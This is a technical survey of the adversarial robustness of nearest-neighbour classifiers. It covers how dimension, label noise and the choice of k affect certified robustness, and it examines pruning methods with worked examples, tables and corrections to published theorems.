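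On MNIST, an attack designed to fool an adversarially trained network changed each pixel by up to 0.5 and reduced the network's accuracy to zero, while nearest neighbours kept 78 per cent accuracy on the same images. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled them but not the network. The 78 per cent is a misleading measure of robustness, because the exact computation described earlier found a one-neighbour rule robust on only 72.94 per cent of images to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

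A follow-up, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), tests the geometric idea more fairly. It trains a network on perturbed inputs from each training point's Voronoi cell instead of from a ball around the point. On MNIST, this network kept 76.3 per cent accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.4, against 2.6 per cent for a network trained on balls of radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 29 per cent accuracy over the range of attack sizes. Both results come from attacks on networks, so they support using Voronoi cells as a training region but don't show whether nearest-neighbour classifiers themselves need less data on images.

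### Local dimension and the order of the neighbours

A high intrinsic dimension also makes the ranking of neighbours fragile. Amsaleg and colleagues studied this without any labels, and Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, restates and corrects their result. Suppose an attacker wants to turn the i-th nearest neighbour of an input into the j-th nearest by moving it towards the input. As n grows, the distance to the i-th neighbour is roughly proportional to (i/n)^(1/ℓ), where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension. The attacker therefore has to cover about

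1 − (j/i)^(1/ℓ)

of the original distance. Making the 100th neighbour the first takes 60 per cent of the distance when ℓ is 5, but only 14 per cent when ℓ is 30.

Furon shows that a change slightly larger than this will only probably succeed, because the neighbour distances are random, whereas Amsaleg and colleagues state that it is certain to succeed. By his formula, a change of exactly this size makes the 100th neighbour the first in 37 per cent of cases. His model fitted six large datasets closely. He also confirmed that ℓ has little to do with the number of coordinates. Network features of CIFAR and ImageNet images, with 2,048 coordinates, often had ℓ above 30, while three datasets with about 100 coordinates often had ℓ below 5.

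A change in rank alters a nearest-neighbour prediction only if the neighbours have different labels. When the classes are separated and the training set is dense, the 100 nearest neighbours of an input may all belong to its own class, in which case their order doesn't matter. As n grows, the distances between these neighbours shrink to zero, so their ranking becomes easier to disturb even as the robustness radius rises towards its limit. For separated classes, a high dimension reduces robustness by increasing the covering distance.

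### Lowering the dimension with learned features

If d* is too high in pixel space, a user can search for neighbours among features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an input. A good feature map removes variation unrelated to the label, which can lower both the intrinsic dimension and the covering distance. However, as with prototypes on network features, the certificates cover changes to the features, not to the input.

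The Lipschitz constant L of the map is the largest factor by which it can stretch any distance. An input change of length t moves the features by at most Lt, so a radius of ε in feature space guarantees a radius of ε/L in input space. With a feature radius of 2 and an L of 10, the input radius is 0.2. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves a version that only requires the bound L to hold near the input.

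A feature map can bring inputs of the same class closer together without bringing different classes closer, so the classifier needs fewer training points to get near the ceiling of s/2. The map cannot raise that ceiling, which applies to every classifier.

The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that most trained networks have a finite Lipschitz constant L, but its value is unknown. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) notes that L is typically very large for deep networks. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

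Nearest-neighbour defences that used such features without a bound were generally less robust than distances in feature space suggested. An attacker who knows the network can look for small input changes that it amplifies. Sitawarin and Wagner measured this amplification on MNIST by the norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which the map stretches a very small change. The table gives their results for several feature maps. The attack lengths, in pixel units, are for a vote among 75 neighbours and are upper limits on the mean radius.

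| Features | Accuracy (%) | Local intrinsic dimension | Amplification | Mean attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 94.57 | 12.87 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Ordinary network | 98.70 | 8.51 | 26.24 | 2.11 |
| Network trained to separate the classes | 99.40 | 7.00 | 37.83 | 1.71 |
| Autoencoder (trained to reproduce its input) | 95.09 | 14.48 | 1.47 | 3.07 |
| Adversarially trained network | 97.26 | 6.47 | 1.76 | 3.04 |

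The ordinary network lowered the dimension by a third, but it amplified small changes 26-fold and was easier to attack than raw pixels. Only the adversarially trained network combined a low dimension with low amplification. The choice of map mattered even more on CIFAR-10. Replacing the last layer with nearest neighbours cut the mean attack length from 0.21 to 0.14 for an ordinary network, but raised it from 1.24 to 2.30 for an adversarially trained one. This increase is encouraging but is not a certificate. In the MNIST experiments, one feature map had looked very robust under the same attack until a different attack found much shorter changes.

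The amplification figures can't replace L in the guarantee either. They are averages over 1,000 images, and the map may stretch distances more at other inputs or at points slightly further from the same input.

Sitawarin and Wagner also built a certified version by applying the triangle bound to the features of a network designed so that L is at most 1. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 96.8 per cent on pixels to 97.5 per cent on the deepest features, but the share of images with a certificate of at least 0.5 fell from 81.0 to 26.7 per cent. The network kept distances from growing but shrank many of them, including those between classes. Features with a known L can give smaller certificates than pixels if the network doesn't preserve the gap between classes.

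Khan and colleagues use prototypes in place of training points and train the network to stay within a chosen L. They add random noise to the training inputs and penalise the network whenever the features move too far. On MNIST, their model kept 52.9 per cent accuracy under a strong attack with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, while the models without the constraint almost completely failed. But random noise tests only some of the possible changes, and the network may exceed L for others, so Khan and colleagues describe this robustness as empirical, not certified.

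A certified version needs a bound that holds by construction, such as one from layers that each have an L of at most 1. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* builds networks this way, though it does not classify by nearest neighbours. Replacing the sampled constraint of Khan and colleagues with such layers would turn their theorem into a certificate, but could cause the shrinking gaps that Sitawarin and Wagner found.

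A sample guarantee on features also requires that the neighbours be examples the network did not learn its features from. Otherwise, the network may have packed those examples more tightly than new inputs of the same class. They would then not be comparable to test inputs, and the law for neighbour distances may not hold. A user who wants to estimate d* in feature space should therefore train the feature map on one part of the data and take the neighbours from another.

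## Choosing k when the labels overlap

More training data raise the radius that theory guarantees for a one-neighbour rule when the classes are separated, but when the labels overlap, more data shrink the robustness radius towards zero for any fixed k. Letting k grow with the number of training points, n, prevents this, but the k neighbours must also stay close to the input, which requires n to be exponential in the dimension.

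If annotators mislabel one example in ten at random, the label probability η(x) is 0.9 or 0.1 everywhere. The same input can then occur with either label, so the class separation s is zero. The label margin Δ, the distance between η(x) and one half, is 0.4.

### Why a fixed k fails

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that for fixed k, the probability that the robustness radius at an input x exceeds any given ε > 0 goes to zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, that η is continuous near x, and that the data have a density there.

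1. Place m small balls within ε of x so that no two overlap. Any number of balls fits if they are small enough, and each has a positive probability of receiving data.
2. With enough training data, every ball contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of a ball's centre then lie inside that ball, so no two centres share a neighbour and their votes are independent.
3. In any one ball, all k neighbours carry the minority label with a probability that stays above some fixed value as n grows. If η is 0.9, this probability is 0.1^k. The chance that it happens in at least one of the m balls is 1 − (1 − 0.1^k)^m, which approaches 1 as m grows.
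4. The same argument gives a ball in which all k neighbours carry the majority label. Two locations within ε of x therefore receive different labels. Whichever label x receives, one of them differs from it, so the radius is at most ε.

If η = 0.9 and k = 1, then 44 balls are enough for a 99 per cent chance that at least one centre receives the minority label. The proof uses a unanimous vote because that is simple to analyse, but a majority is enough to change the label. The table uses majorities, again with η = 0.9. Its last column gives the fewest training points that could fill the balls, which is the number of balls times k.

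| k | Chance that the minority label wins in one ball | Balls for a 99% chance of at least one win | Training points in those balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 163 | 489 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 536 | 2,680 |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 15,600 | 171,000 |
| 21 | 0.0000014 | 3.4 million | 71 million |

In practice the label changes somewhat sooner, because the balls leave out overlapping groups of neighbours. A moderate k still delays the collapse for a long time where one label is much more probable, but it helps far less near the class boundary. For example, with η = 0.6 and k = 21, about 25 balls are enough for the label to change.

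A one-neighbour rule can remain accurate while its astuteness at every positive radius goes to zero. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the rule's accuracy approaches at least 1 − 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. With one label in ten wrong, R is 0.1 and the limit is 82 per cent, because the prediction and the test label are both the majority label with probability 0.81 and both the minority label with probability 0.01.

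The collapse is slower in higher dimensions. For k = 1, the radius at an input with the majority label is at most the distance to the nearest training point with the minority label. For uniform data in a unit square with 10 per cent label noise, this distance has a median of 0.047 at n = 1,000 and 0.0015 at n = 1,000,000. In general, it shrinks as n^(−1/d*), like the neighbour distances in the previous section. At an intrinsic dimension d* of 13, close to the MNIST estimate given there, a thousand times as much data would shorten it only by a factor of 1.7.

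That helps little in high dimensions, where even a small amount of label noise causes most of the loss of robustness. When d* is 13 and one label in ten is wrong, the nearest wrongly labelled point is typically only 18 per cent further away than the nearest correctly labelled one, so the triangle bound (m − h)/2 is about 9 per cent of the distance to the nearest neighbour. A low intrinsic dimension does not make a fixed k robust either. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri note that their proof also works, with more effort, for data on a lower-dimensional surface.

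### How a large k restores robustness

For the k-nearest-neighbour rule to be robust at x, the vote must be correct at every point within r of x. The vote at such a point can be wrong because the neighbours are so far away that they reflect a different part of the distribution, or because there are so few of them that chance decides the result.

The robust interior is the set of inputs for which the first problem does not arise. Around each location x′ within r of an input x, there is a smallest ball that has probability p. The input x belongs to the robust interior if the same label is the more probable one, with a margin greater than Δ, at every point in all of these balls. Because p is slightly more than k/n, the ball around x′ contains the k nearest neighbours of x′ with high probability.

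If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the Bayes-optimal classifier switches labels at 0.5. It is therefore robust at r = 0.1 on inputs up to 0.4 and from 0.6, which make up 80 per cent of the data. With Δ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the robust interior is smaller. For an input above 0.5 to be in it, all the input's possible neighbours must lie above 0.6. The attacker can move the input down by 0.1, and the neighbourhood extends a further 0.05 below that, so the input must be at least 0.75. By symmetry, the interior consists of the inputs up to 0.25 and from 0.75, or half the data.

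Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that a large enough k solves the second problem throughout the robust interior. If k is at least a constant times

√(d n log n + n log(1/δ)) / Δ,

then with probability at least 1 − 3δ over the training data, the rule has a robustness radius of at least r at every input in the interior. As n grows, the user can let both Δ and k/n shrink to zero. Under mild continuity conditions, the interior then approaches the region where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust, which in the example means that it grows from 50 to 80 per cent of the data. The theorem can promise no more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has, and for the sine-wave labels described at the start, that is none at all.

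The proof relies on uniform convergence, meaning that the label averages of all possible neighbourhoods are close to their expected values at the same time. An attacker can choose among infinitely many locations, but the vote at each depends only on which k training points are nearest, and balls in d dimensions can pick out at most about n^(d+1) different subsets of n points. For any one set of k neighbours whose margins all exceed Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority to exp(−2kΔ²). Summing over all the subsets limits the chance of a wrong majority anywhere to n^(d+1) × exp(−2kΔ²), which the user can make as small as they like by increasing k.

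### The two costs of dimension

The dimension d affects the vote and the neighbourhood very differently. It affects the vote only through the number of subsets, whose logarithm is about d log n. Since k cannot exceed n, the theorem requires √(d n log n)/Δ to be less than n, up to the constant, so n must exceed roughly d log n/Δ². With Δ = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, this takes about 1,500 training points for d = 2 and about 6,200 for d = 7.

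The neighbourhood requirement is much harder to meet. If the data fill a unit cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds a share k/n of them has sides of length (k/n)^(1/d). Take n = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.1, again setting the unknown constant to 1 and omitting the term in δ. For d = 2, k is about 53,000 and the neighbourhood spans 23 per cent of each axis. For d = 7, k is about 98,000 and the neighbourhood spans 72 per cent. Few inputs can have a robust interior of that size around them unless one label dominates nearly everywhere.

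The neighbourhood shrinks slowly as the training set grows. Under this theorem k/n falls as 1/√n, ignoring the logarithm, so the side of the cube shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)). For d = 7, halving the side takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as much data. The paper that presented the theorem describes such values of k as too high for practical use, and proposes pruning the training set and using one neighbour instead.

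### How fast k really has to grow

In 2018, it was unclear what happens between a fixed k and a k of order √n, and whether k has to grow as fast as √n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) prove in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* that any growth rate faster than log n is enough, though for a goal slightly different from robustness at a fixed radius. They give each input its own region, which contains all locations closer to it than to any input whose most probable label is different or tied. In the example with η(x) = x, the region of the input 0.3 extends up to 0.4, halfway to the boundary.

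A method is neighbourhood consistent if, as the number of training points n grows, its accuracy under attack approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier's accuracy without an attack. An input counts as correctly classified under attack only if the method gives the correct label throughout a slightly shrunken version of that input's region. The k-nearest-neighbour rule is neighbourhood consistent for every distribution if k/n goes to zero and k grows faster than log n.

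Choosing k to be at most a constant times log n fails, by an argument much like the one for fixed k. In the same example, consider a thin slice of inputs just below one half, where label 1 is only slightly less probable than label 0. The slice contains a fixed share of the n training points, which form on the order of n/log n separate groups of k neighbours. Each group has the wrong majority with a probability of about n^(−c), and c is below 1 if the slice is close enough to one half. The number of groups grows faster than this probability shrinks, so for large n some group almost certainly has the wrong majority. That one error means the classifier is not robust at any input whose region includes the slice, and these inputs make up a fixed share of the data.

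The counting argument for uniform convergence gives the matching upper limit for a fixed radius r, without an unknown constant. The chance of a wrong majority anywhere in the robust interior is at most δ if

k ≥ ((d + 1) ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (2Δ²).

For a small margin Δ, votes keep going wrong as n grows unless k is at least about ln n/(2Δ²), so the k given by this formula is too large by a factor of at most about d + 1. The 2018 theorem requires a far larger k, which seems to come from a loose step in the algebra. The proof leads to a quadratic inequality in √(k/n), but the theorem applies the solution to k/n. This is valid because k/n is less than 1, but it makes the requirement stricter than necessary. If the solution is applied to √(k/n) instead, k only needs to be of order d log n/Δ².

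The next table shows the effect of the smaller k for Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The last two columns give the number of training points at which the neighbourhood spans 20 per cent of each axis, first under the 2018 theorem with its constant set to 1 and then under the formula above.

| d | k at n = 1,000,000 | Share of each axis | n for 20%, 2018 theorem | n for 20%, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,300 | 5% | 1.8 million | 46,000 |
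| 7 | 5,800 | 48% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 650 million |
| 784 | 540,000 | 99.9% | about 10¹¹⁰⁴ | about 10⁵⁵⁶ |

The smaller k makes the rule practical in two dimensions. In seven, it reduces the data requirement by a factor of about 200,000, but the rule still needs 650 million training points. The smaller k halves the exponent in the neighbourhood's data requirement, which still grows exponentially with d.

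Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove only what happens in the limit, but their experiments give early evidence about finite samples. They tested kernel classifiers, in which every training point votes with a weight that falls with distance, on two-dimensional circles with 20 per cent label noise. With weights that fell exponentially, the share of inputs labelled correctly throughout their regions approached 80 per cent, the best possible value. With weights that fell only polynomially, the classifier was accurate but not robust. Both results match the theory, but each measurement averaged only three trials of 20 test inputs, and the search for attacks covered only a grid of altered inputs, so it could have missed some.

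### Rates for finite samples

A finite-sample bound needs an assumption about how quickly η changes. Jiang (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, bounds the error of a nearest-neighbour average at all locations at once. Applied to classification, the average is the share of the k neighbours with label 1, and the quantity it estimates is η. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every location x is at most

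(largest change in η within distance A(k/n)^(1/d) of x) + √((d ln n + ln(2/δ))/k),

where A depends on the density and the shape of the region that the data fill. The first term is the cost of a wide neighbourhood and the second is the cost of a small vote. (Jiang assumes noise with the same distribution everywhere. The noise in 0/1 labels varies with η, but it is bounded, so the argument should carry over.)

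A bound of this kind gives a robustness radius. If the error is below Δ everywhere, the k-nearest-neighbour rule agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier wherever the margin is at least Δ. Its radius at such an input is therefore at least the distance to the nearest location with a margin below Δ, provided the altered input stays within the region the data fill.

Increasing k makes the vote more reliable but widens the neighbourhood. If η changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, the error from noise in the vote and the error from the neighbourhood's width balance when k is of order n^(2/(d+2)). The total error is then of order n^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With all constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10^(d+2) training points, which is 10,000 for d = 2 and a billion for d = 7.

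The theorem's constants make it hard to use. It requires k to be at least 256 × d × ln²(4/δ) × ln n, which is about 136,000 for d = 2, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000,000. Its value lies in the rate and in a second version for data on a smooth surface. In that version, the neighbourhood term depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension, but the vote term still contains the full number of coordinates. This version suits image data, but η is defined only on the surface, so the bound does not directly cover an attacker who moves an input off it.

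No other method could improve much on this rate. The minimax rate is the smallest error, as a function of n, that any method can guarantee for every function of a given smoothness. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, derive it for an attacker who can move each input by up to r. They measure the largest error over all inputs and all permitted moves. For functions that change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, the minimax rate is

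(log n/n)^(1/(d+2)) + r,

up to constant factors. The first term is the minimax rate without an attacker. The second remains even if the function is known exactly, because a method that sees an altered input cannot tell which original it came from. If the function ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 over the possible originals, the best single answer is 0.5, and it can be wrong by 0.1.

Peng and Yang also construct a method that attains the rate. It first estimates the function as if there were no attacker, then replaces each estimate with the midpoint of the largest and smallest estimates within the attacker's reach. Its error is at most the ordinary error of the estimate plus the unavoidable error. An attack does less harm if it is confined to directions in which the function changes slowly.

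Because the two terms add up, the attack hardly matters until r reaches the size of the first term. For n = 1,000,000 and constants set to 1, r reaches that size at about 0.06 for d = 2 and 0.29 for d = 7. The threshold is higher in seven dimensions because the error from too little data is already so large that a moderate attack adds little to it, not because the classifier is more robust. Enough data to estimate a function accurately at every location is also enough to estimate it robustly, and the hard part in high dimensions is the ordinary estimation.

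*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) extends the result to errors averaged over inputs, where the error is again the sum of an ordinary term and an attack term. Its method fits polynomials to the data in small windows. The usual window size is optimal against weak attacks but needs adjusting against strong ones. Another version sets the window size from the data, without requiring the attack size or the smoothness of the function, and this increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

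These rates all concern errors in a function's value, but an attack on a classifier succeeds only if it changes the label. For classification, Peng and Yang cite Xing and colleagues, who in 2021 derived a minimax rate and showed that a nearest-neighbour rule attains it. However, Xing and colleagues considered perturbations drawn at random from a sphere, which are much less harmful than worst-case ones. So the required growth of k is known, but the minimax rate for nearest-neighbour classification under worst-case perturbations appears to be open.

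### Choosing k in practice

The choice of k depends first on whether the labels overlap enough to matter. The one-neighbour error rate gives a rough upper estimate of the label noise. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, the error approaches 2e(1 − e) as the data grows, and with limited data it is usually higher. An error of 18 per cent suggests at most about 10 per cent label noise, and the 3.1 per cent error on MNIST suggests at most 1.6 per cent. With clean labels and separated classes, k = 1 has a better sample guarantee than larger k.

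A second check is to compute certificates for the same test inputs at a fixed k, first with a random half of the training data and then with all of it. If the median certificate rises, the covering distance is probably the main problem and more data will help. If it falls, the harm from additional wrongly labelled neighbours probably outweighs the benefit of the extra data, and k should be larger. A deployed system that keeps adding labelled examples needs this check from time to time, because a k that was large enough at first may become too small.

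If noise is the problem and the dimension is low, the formula for k gives a starting point. For n = 100,000, d = 2, a margin of 0.4 and δ = 0.01, it gives k = 123, and the neighbourhood spans 3.5 per cent of each axis. Halving the margin to cover inputs nearer the boundary multiplies k by four. The formula is conservative, so smaller values are also worth trying.

The user should then measure the distance from typical inputs to their k-th nearest neighbour. A radius of r is realistic only if the more probable label stays the same out to roughly r plus that distance. In high dimensions, there may be no k that passes this test. With MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 coordinates, the formula gives k = 27,000 for a margin of 0.4. A more careful count of the subsets would halve that number, but it would still exceed the roughly 6,000 images of each digit, so most votes would come from other digits.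 For such data, the user needs fewer dimensions or a cleaner training set, because raising k cannot help.

The final choice should rest on certified robust accuracy. The user can compute it for several odd values of k on validation data, choose the best k, and report its result on separate test data. This may result in a smaller k than the theory would, because the certificate for general k weakens as k grows.

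Random label noise also limits that certificate. The certificate cannot exceed the distance from the input to the q-th nearest training point of another class, where q = (k + 1)/2, because moving the input to a point always makes that point the nearest. If one label in ten is wrong, the q-th such point is typically among the roughly 5k nearest training points. In the two-dimensional example with k = 123, this limits the certificate to about 0.044 at a typical input, even if the true radius is 0.3. A large k can therefore make a classifier robust without making it certifiable. Pruning removes the wrongly labelled points that cause this limit.

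## Removing training points to separate the classes

A one-neighbour rule is robust at an input if a training point with the right label lies close by and all training points with other labels lie far away. Pruning deletes training points until those with different labels are at least a chosen distance apart, which we call the gap g. Suppose the nearest remaining training point is at distance a from an input x. Every remaining point with another label is then at least g − a from x, and the triangle bound gives

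radius ≥ g/2 − a.

When g equals s, this is less than the (s − a)/2 of the earlier relation, because the gap holds only between training points, not between training points and new inputs. Pruning also has a drawback, since deleting points near x increases a. A wide gap makes the predicted label robust even when that label is wrong.

### Robust 1-NN

In 2018, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proposed Robust 1-NN, a pruning method for data with two labels. The user chooses a distance r, a vote margin Δ and a failure probability δ.

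1. For each training point, count the labels of its k nearest training points, with k = 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ². If the share with label 1 is above ½ + Δ or below ½ − Δ, the majority is the point's confident label. Otherwise the point has none.
2. Protect a training point if its own label equals its confident label and all training points within r of it have that same confident label.
3. Find the largest subset of the training data that includes every protected point and in which points with different labels are more than r apart.
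4. Give each new input the label of the nearest point in this subset.

Such a subset always exists, because two protected points with different labels cannot lie within r of each other. If they did, each would need the other's label as its confident label.

Protecting points from deletion makes the result more stable. Suppose the classes must be at least 1 apart, and one class has training points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line while the other has them at 2.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. Deleting either 2 or 2.5 is enough and leaves six points, but the boundary lies at 1.75 if 2 is deleted and at 3.5 if 2.5 is deleted. Protection prevents such jumps wherever a large vote determines the label of the whole surrounding region.

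The vote needs many neighbours. In their experiments, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri set Δ to 0.45 and δ to 0.1, which gives k = 157 for 2,000 training points. A vote is then confident only if at most 7 of the 157 neighbours disagree. If one label in ten were wrong at random, only about one vote in a hundred would be confident, so the algorithm would protect almost no training points. With Δ = 0.1, votes could be confident despite such noise, but each would need 3,179 neighbours, more than the whole training set.

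### The theorem and a missing factor of two

As described at the start, the theorem for Robust 1-NN promises a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the training data. It applies to inputs x in the robust interior for radius r + τ, provided the ball of radius τ around x has a probability of at least

2C₀ (d log n + log(1/δ)) / n,

where C₀ is an unspecified constant.

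The proof first shows that every such ball contains a training point with the more probable label. The algorithm protects that point, so every remaining point with another label is more than r away from it. Therefore x is within τ of a point with its own label and more than r − τ from every remaining point with another label. By the triangle bound, the radius is at least (r − 2τ)/2, half of what the theorem states. The last step of the printed proof checks only altered inputs within τ of x.

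A simple example shows why the missing factor matters. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, with label 0 below 0.5 and label 1 above it, and are twice as dense above 0.5 as below. With r = 0.1 and a large n, deleting as few points as possible removes those between 0.4 and 0.5, where the data are sparser, and puts the boundary near 0.45. An input at 0.39 then has a radius of about 0.06. With τ = 0.005, the theorem would give it a radius of 0.09, while the corrected bound gives 0.045. Guaranteeing a radius of 0.1 with the corrected bound requires running the algorithm with r = 0.2 + 2τ.

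### What the theorem guarantees for three datasets

The probability condition determines whether the theorem applies to any inputs. The table evaluates it for the three datasets in the 2018 experiments, with δ = 0.1. Half moons is a synthetic set of two interlocking crescents, and the task for Abalone is to predict from seven measurements whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years. The fourth column omits the constant 2C₀. The last column uses an inequality from the paper's appendix whose constants are known. It gives the probability that a ball's majority-label examples must have to guarantee that the ball contains one: (8/n)((d + 1) ln 2n + ln(8/δ)).

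| Dataset | n | d | Without the constant | With known constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half moons | 2,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 500 | 7 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 2,000 | 784 | 3.0 | 26 |

The theorem gives no guarantee for MNIST unless 2C₀ is below about one third, because the required probability would otherwise exceed 1. With the known constants, it gives none for Abalone either, unless nearly all the examples have the same label and lie within τ of each other. Even for half moons, the ball would have to hold about an eighth of all the data, which requires a large τ and makes r − 2τ small.

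Part of this comes from the d log n term, which the theorem needs because it covers every ball in the space at once. On average, 99 per cent of inputs will have a nearby training point if majority-label examples in the ball have a probability of 4.6/n, as with the evenly filled boxes earlier. For n = 2,000 that is 0.0023, whatever the dimension. A ball with this probability reaches roughly to the fifth-nearest training point of the input's own label. In 784 dimensions that point is usually far away, so the dimension still matters through the size of τ. A user can measure this distance on held-out data and compare it with r/2.

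### Accuracy under attack

The 2018 results described at the start were good on half moons and Abalone and mixed on MNIST. They measure accuracy under attack, not certified robustness, so they cannot show that the guarantee holds, especially on MNIST.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also compared Robust 1-NN with adversarial training, which adds attacked copies of the training points, with their original labels, to the training set. Robust 1-NN did better on half moons and Abalone at every attack size when the attacker knew the classifier. The Abalone test set had only 100 examples, so differences of a few percentage points there could be due to chance.

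The choice of r probably explains part of the mixed result on MNIST. For every defence, the experimenters chose the setting that gave the highest validation accuracy against the largest attack in the experiment. This favours wide gaps, which reduce accuracy when attacks are small. The lead at large attack sizes also calls for caution, because the experimenters report that digits become ambiguous even to people when the alteration has a Euclidean length of 3.

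The paper's strongest attack moves the input x in a straight line towards x′, the nearest training point with another label. However, the printed formula adds a multiple of x − x′ to x, which moves it away from x′. This is probably a misprint, because the paper describes the altered images of the digit 1 as having a faint horizontal stroke or the shadow of a 7, as moving towards a 7 would produce. A reimplementation should reverse the sign, since the printed version would make almost any classifier look robust.

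### Adversarial pruning

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* proposes adversarial pruning, which deletes as few training points as possible so that the remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. The method does not use confident votes. The user can then train any classifier on the remaining points.

The computation uses a graph in which each training point is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their labels differ and they are too close together. Deleting the fewest nodes so that no edge remains is called the minimum vertex cover problem. With two labels, every edge runs from one class to the other, so the smallest number of deletions equals the size of the largest matching, which is the largest set of edges no two of which share a node.

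If the earlier example with a gap of 1 also has a mislabelled point of the first class at 5.2, that point is too close to 5, 5.5 and 6. The points at 2 and 2.5 are still too close to each other. The edges from 2 to 2.5 and from 5.2 to 5 share no nodes, so at least two points must be deleted. Deleting 5.2 and either 2 or 2.5 removes every edge, so two deletions are enough. Pruning deletes the mislabelled point because keeping it would require deleting all three of 5, 5.5 and 6.

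For a graph with m edges, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds the largest matching in time proportional to m√n. Close pairs are usually rare, and if m is proportional to n, the time grows only as n^1.5. With three or more labels, finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. Deleting extra points leaves less data, but the gap is just as wide, so the bound g/2 − a still holds.

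Pruning removes label noise only if the mislabelled points have close neighbours. Suppose 1,000 training points fill a unit square evenly and the gap is 0.05. Each point then has about eight others within the gap, so if one label in ten is wrong, pruning deletes most of the mislabelled points. In a seven-dimensional unit cube, the gap would have to be about 0.3 for a point to have even one neighbour within it on average. With a smaller gap, most mislabelled points have no edges, so pruning leaves them in the training set.

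### The classifier that pruning approximates

The most astute classifier at radius r, described at the start, is defined by a problem over the data distribution. Adversarial pruning solves the same problem over the training set, so it counts points instead of adding up probability.

In the previous section's example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x. With r = 0.1 and a large training set, pruning keeps the points with label 0 up to 0.4 and those with label 1 from 0.6. It deletes all the points in between (20 per cent of the data) and the points with the minority label on either side (another 16 per cent). One nearest neighbour on the remaining points puts the boundary at 0.5 and has an astuteness of 64 per cent at radius 0.1, which is the best possible value. Without pruning, its astuteness goes to zero as n grows.

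Once r exceeds 0.207 in this example, keeping both labels would preserve less than half the data, so the best pruning switches abruptly to keeping only one label. The classifier then predicts that label for every input, which makes it robust everywhere but correct only half the time.

The theorem for Robust 1-NN covers only inputs where the Bayes-optimal classifier is itself robust. It therefore gives no guarantee for the sine-wave labels described at the start, although even a constant classifier has an astuteness of one half there.

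### Exact measurements

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* tested pruning on nine two-label datasets, with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and attacks measured by the largest change in any feature. It computed exact radii for one nearest neighbour. The image datasets were reduced to 25 features, so their radii refer to changes in those features, not in pixels. One reason for the reduction is that any two different black-and-white images are exactly 1 apart in maximum-coordinate distance, so pruning cannot tell near pairs from far ones.

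The table shows results for the one-nearest-neighbour classifier at several settings of the paper's separation parameter. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent on 200 test examples, then the mean radius over 100 correctly classified ones. A dash means the classifier predicted only one label or had a training accuracy below 50 per cent.

| Dataset | n | d | No pruning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
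| Half moons | 2,000 | 2 | 92.0 / 0.058 | 91.5 / 0.151 | 84.0 / 0.161 | 48.0 / – |
| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 69.5 / 0.035 | 70.0 / 0.035 | 66.0 / 0.164 | 66.0 / 0.375 |
| Cancer | 483 | 10 | 95.0 / 0.137 | 95.0 / 0.137 | 95.0 / 0.193 | 96.5 / 0.261 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt against shirt | 12,000 | 25 | 80.0 / 0.029 | 82.0 / 0.031 | 76.5 / 0.075 | 49.5 / – |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 25 | 97.5 / 0.070 | 97.5 / 0.072 | 96.5 / 0.097 | 81.0 / 0.118 |

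The separation parameter is probably the gap g itself, although the paper's definition requires a gap of 2r. With the parameter at 0.5, the MNIST rule was still right 81 per cent of the time. If 0.5 meant a gap of 1, the full range of a feature, almost no two images could be far enough apart and only one digit would remain.

On the cancer data, pruning raised the mean radius by 41 per cent at a setting of 0.3 and by 91 per cent at 0.5, with no loss of accuracy. On half moons, a setting of 0.1 raised the mean radius by a factor of 2.6 and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Widening the gap with a setting of 0.3 added only 0.010 more to the radius and lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points. On MNIST, a setting of 0.1 deleted only 3 of the 13,007 images and changed almost nothing.

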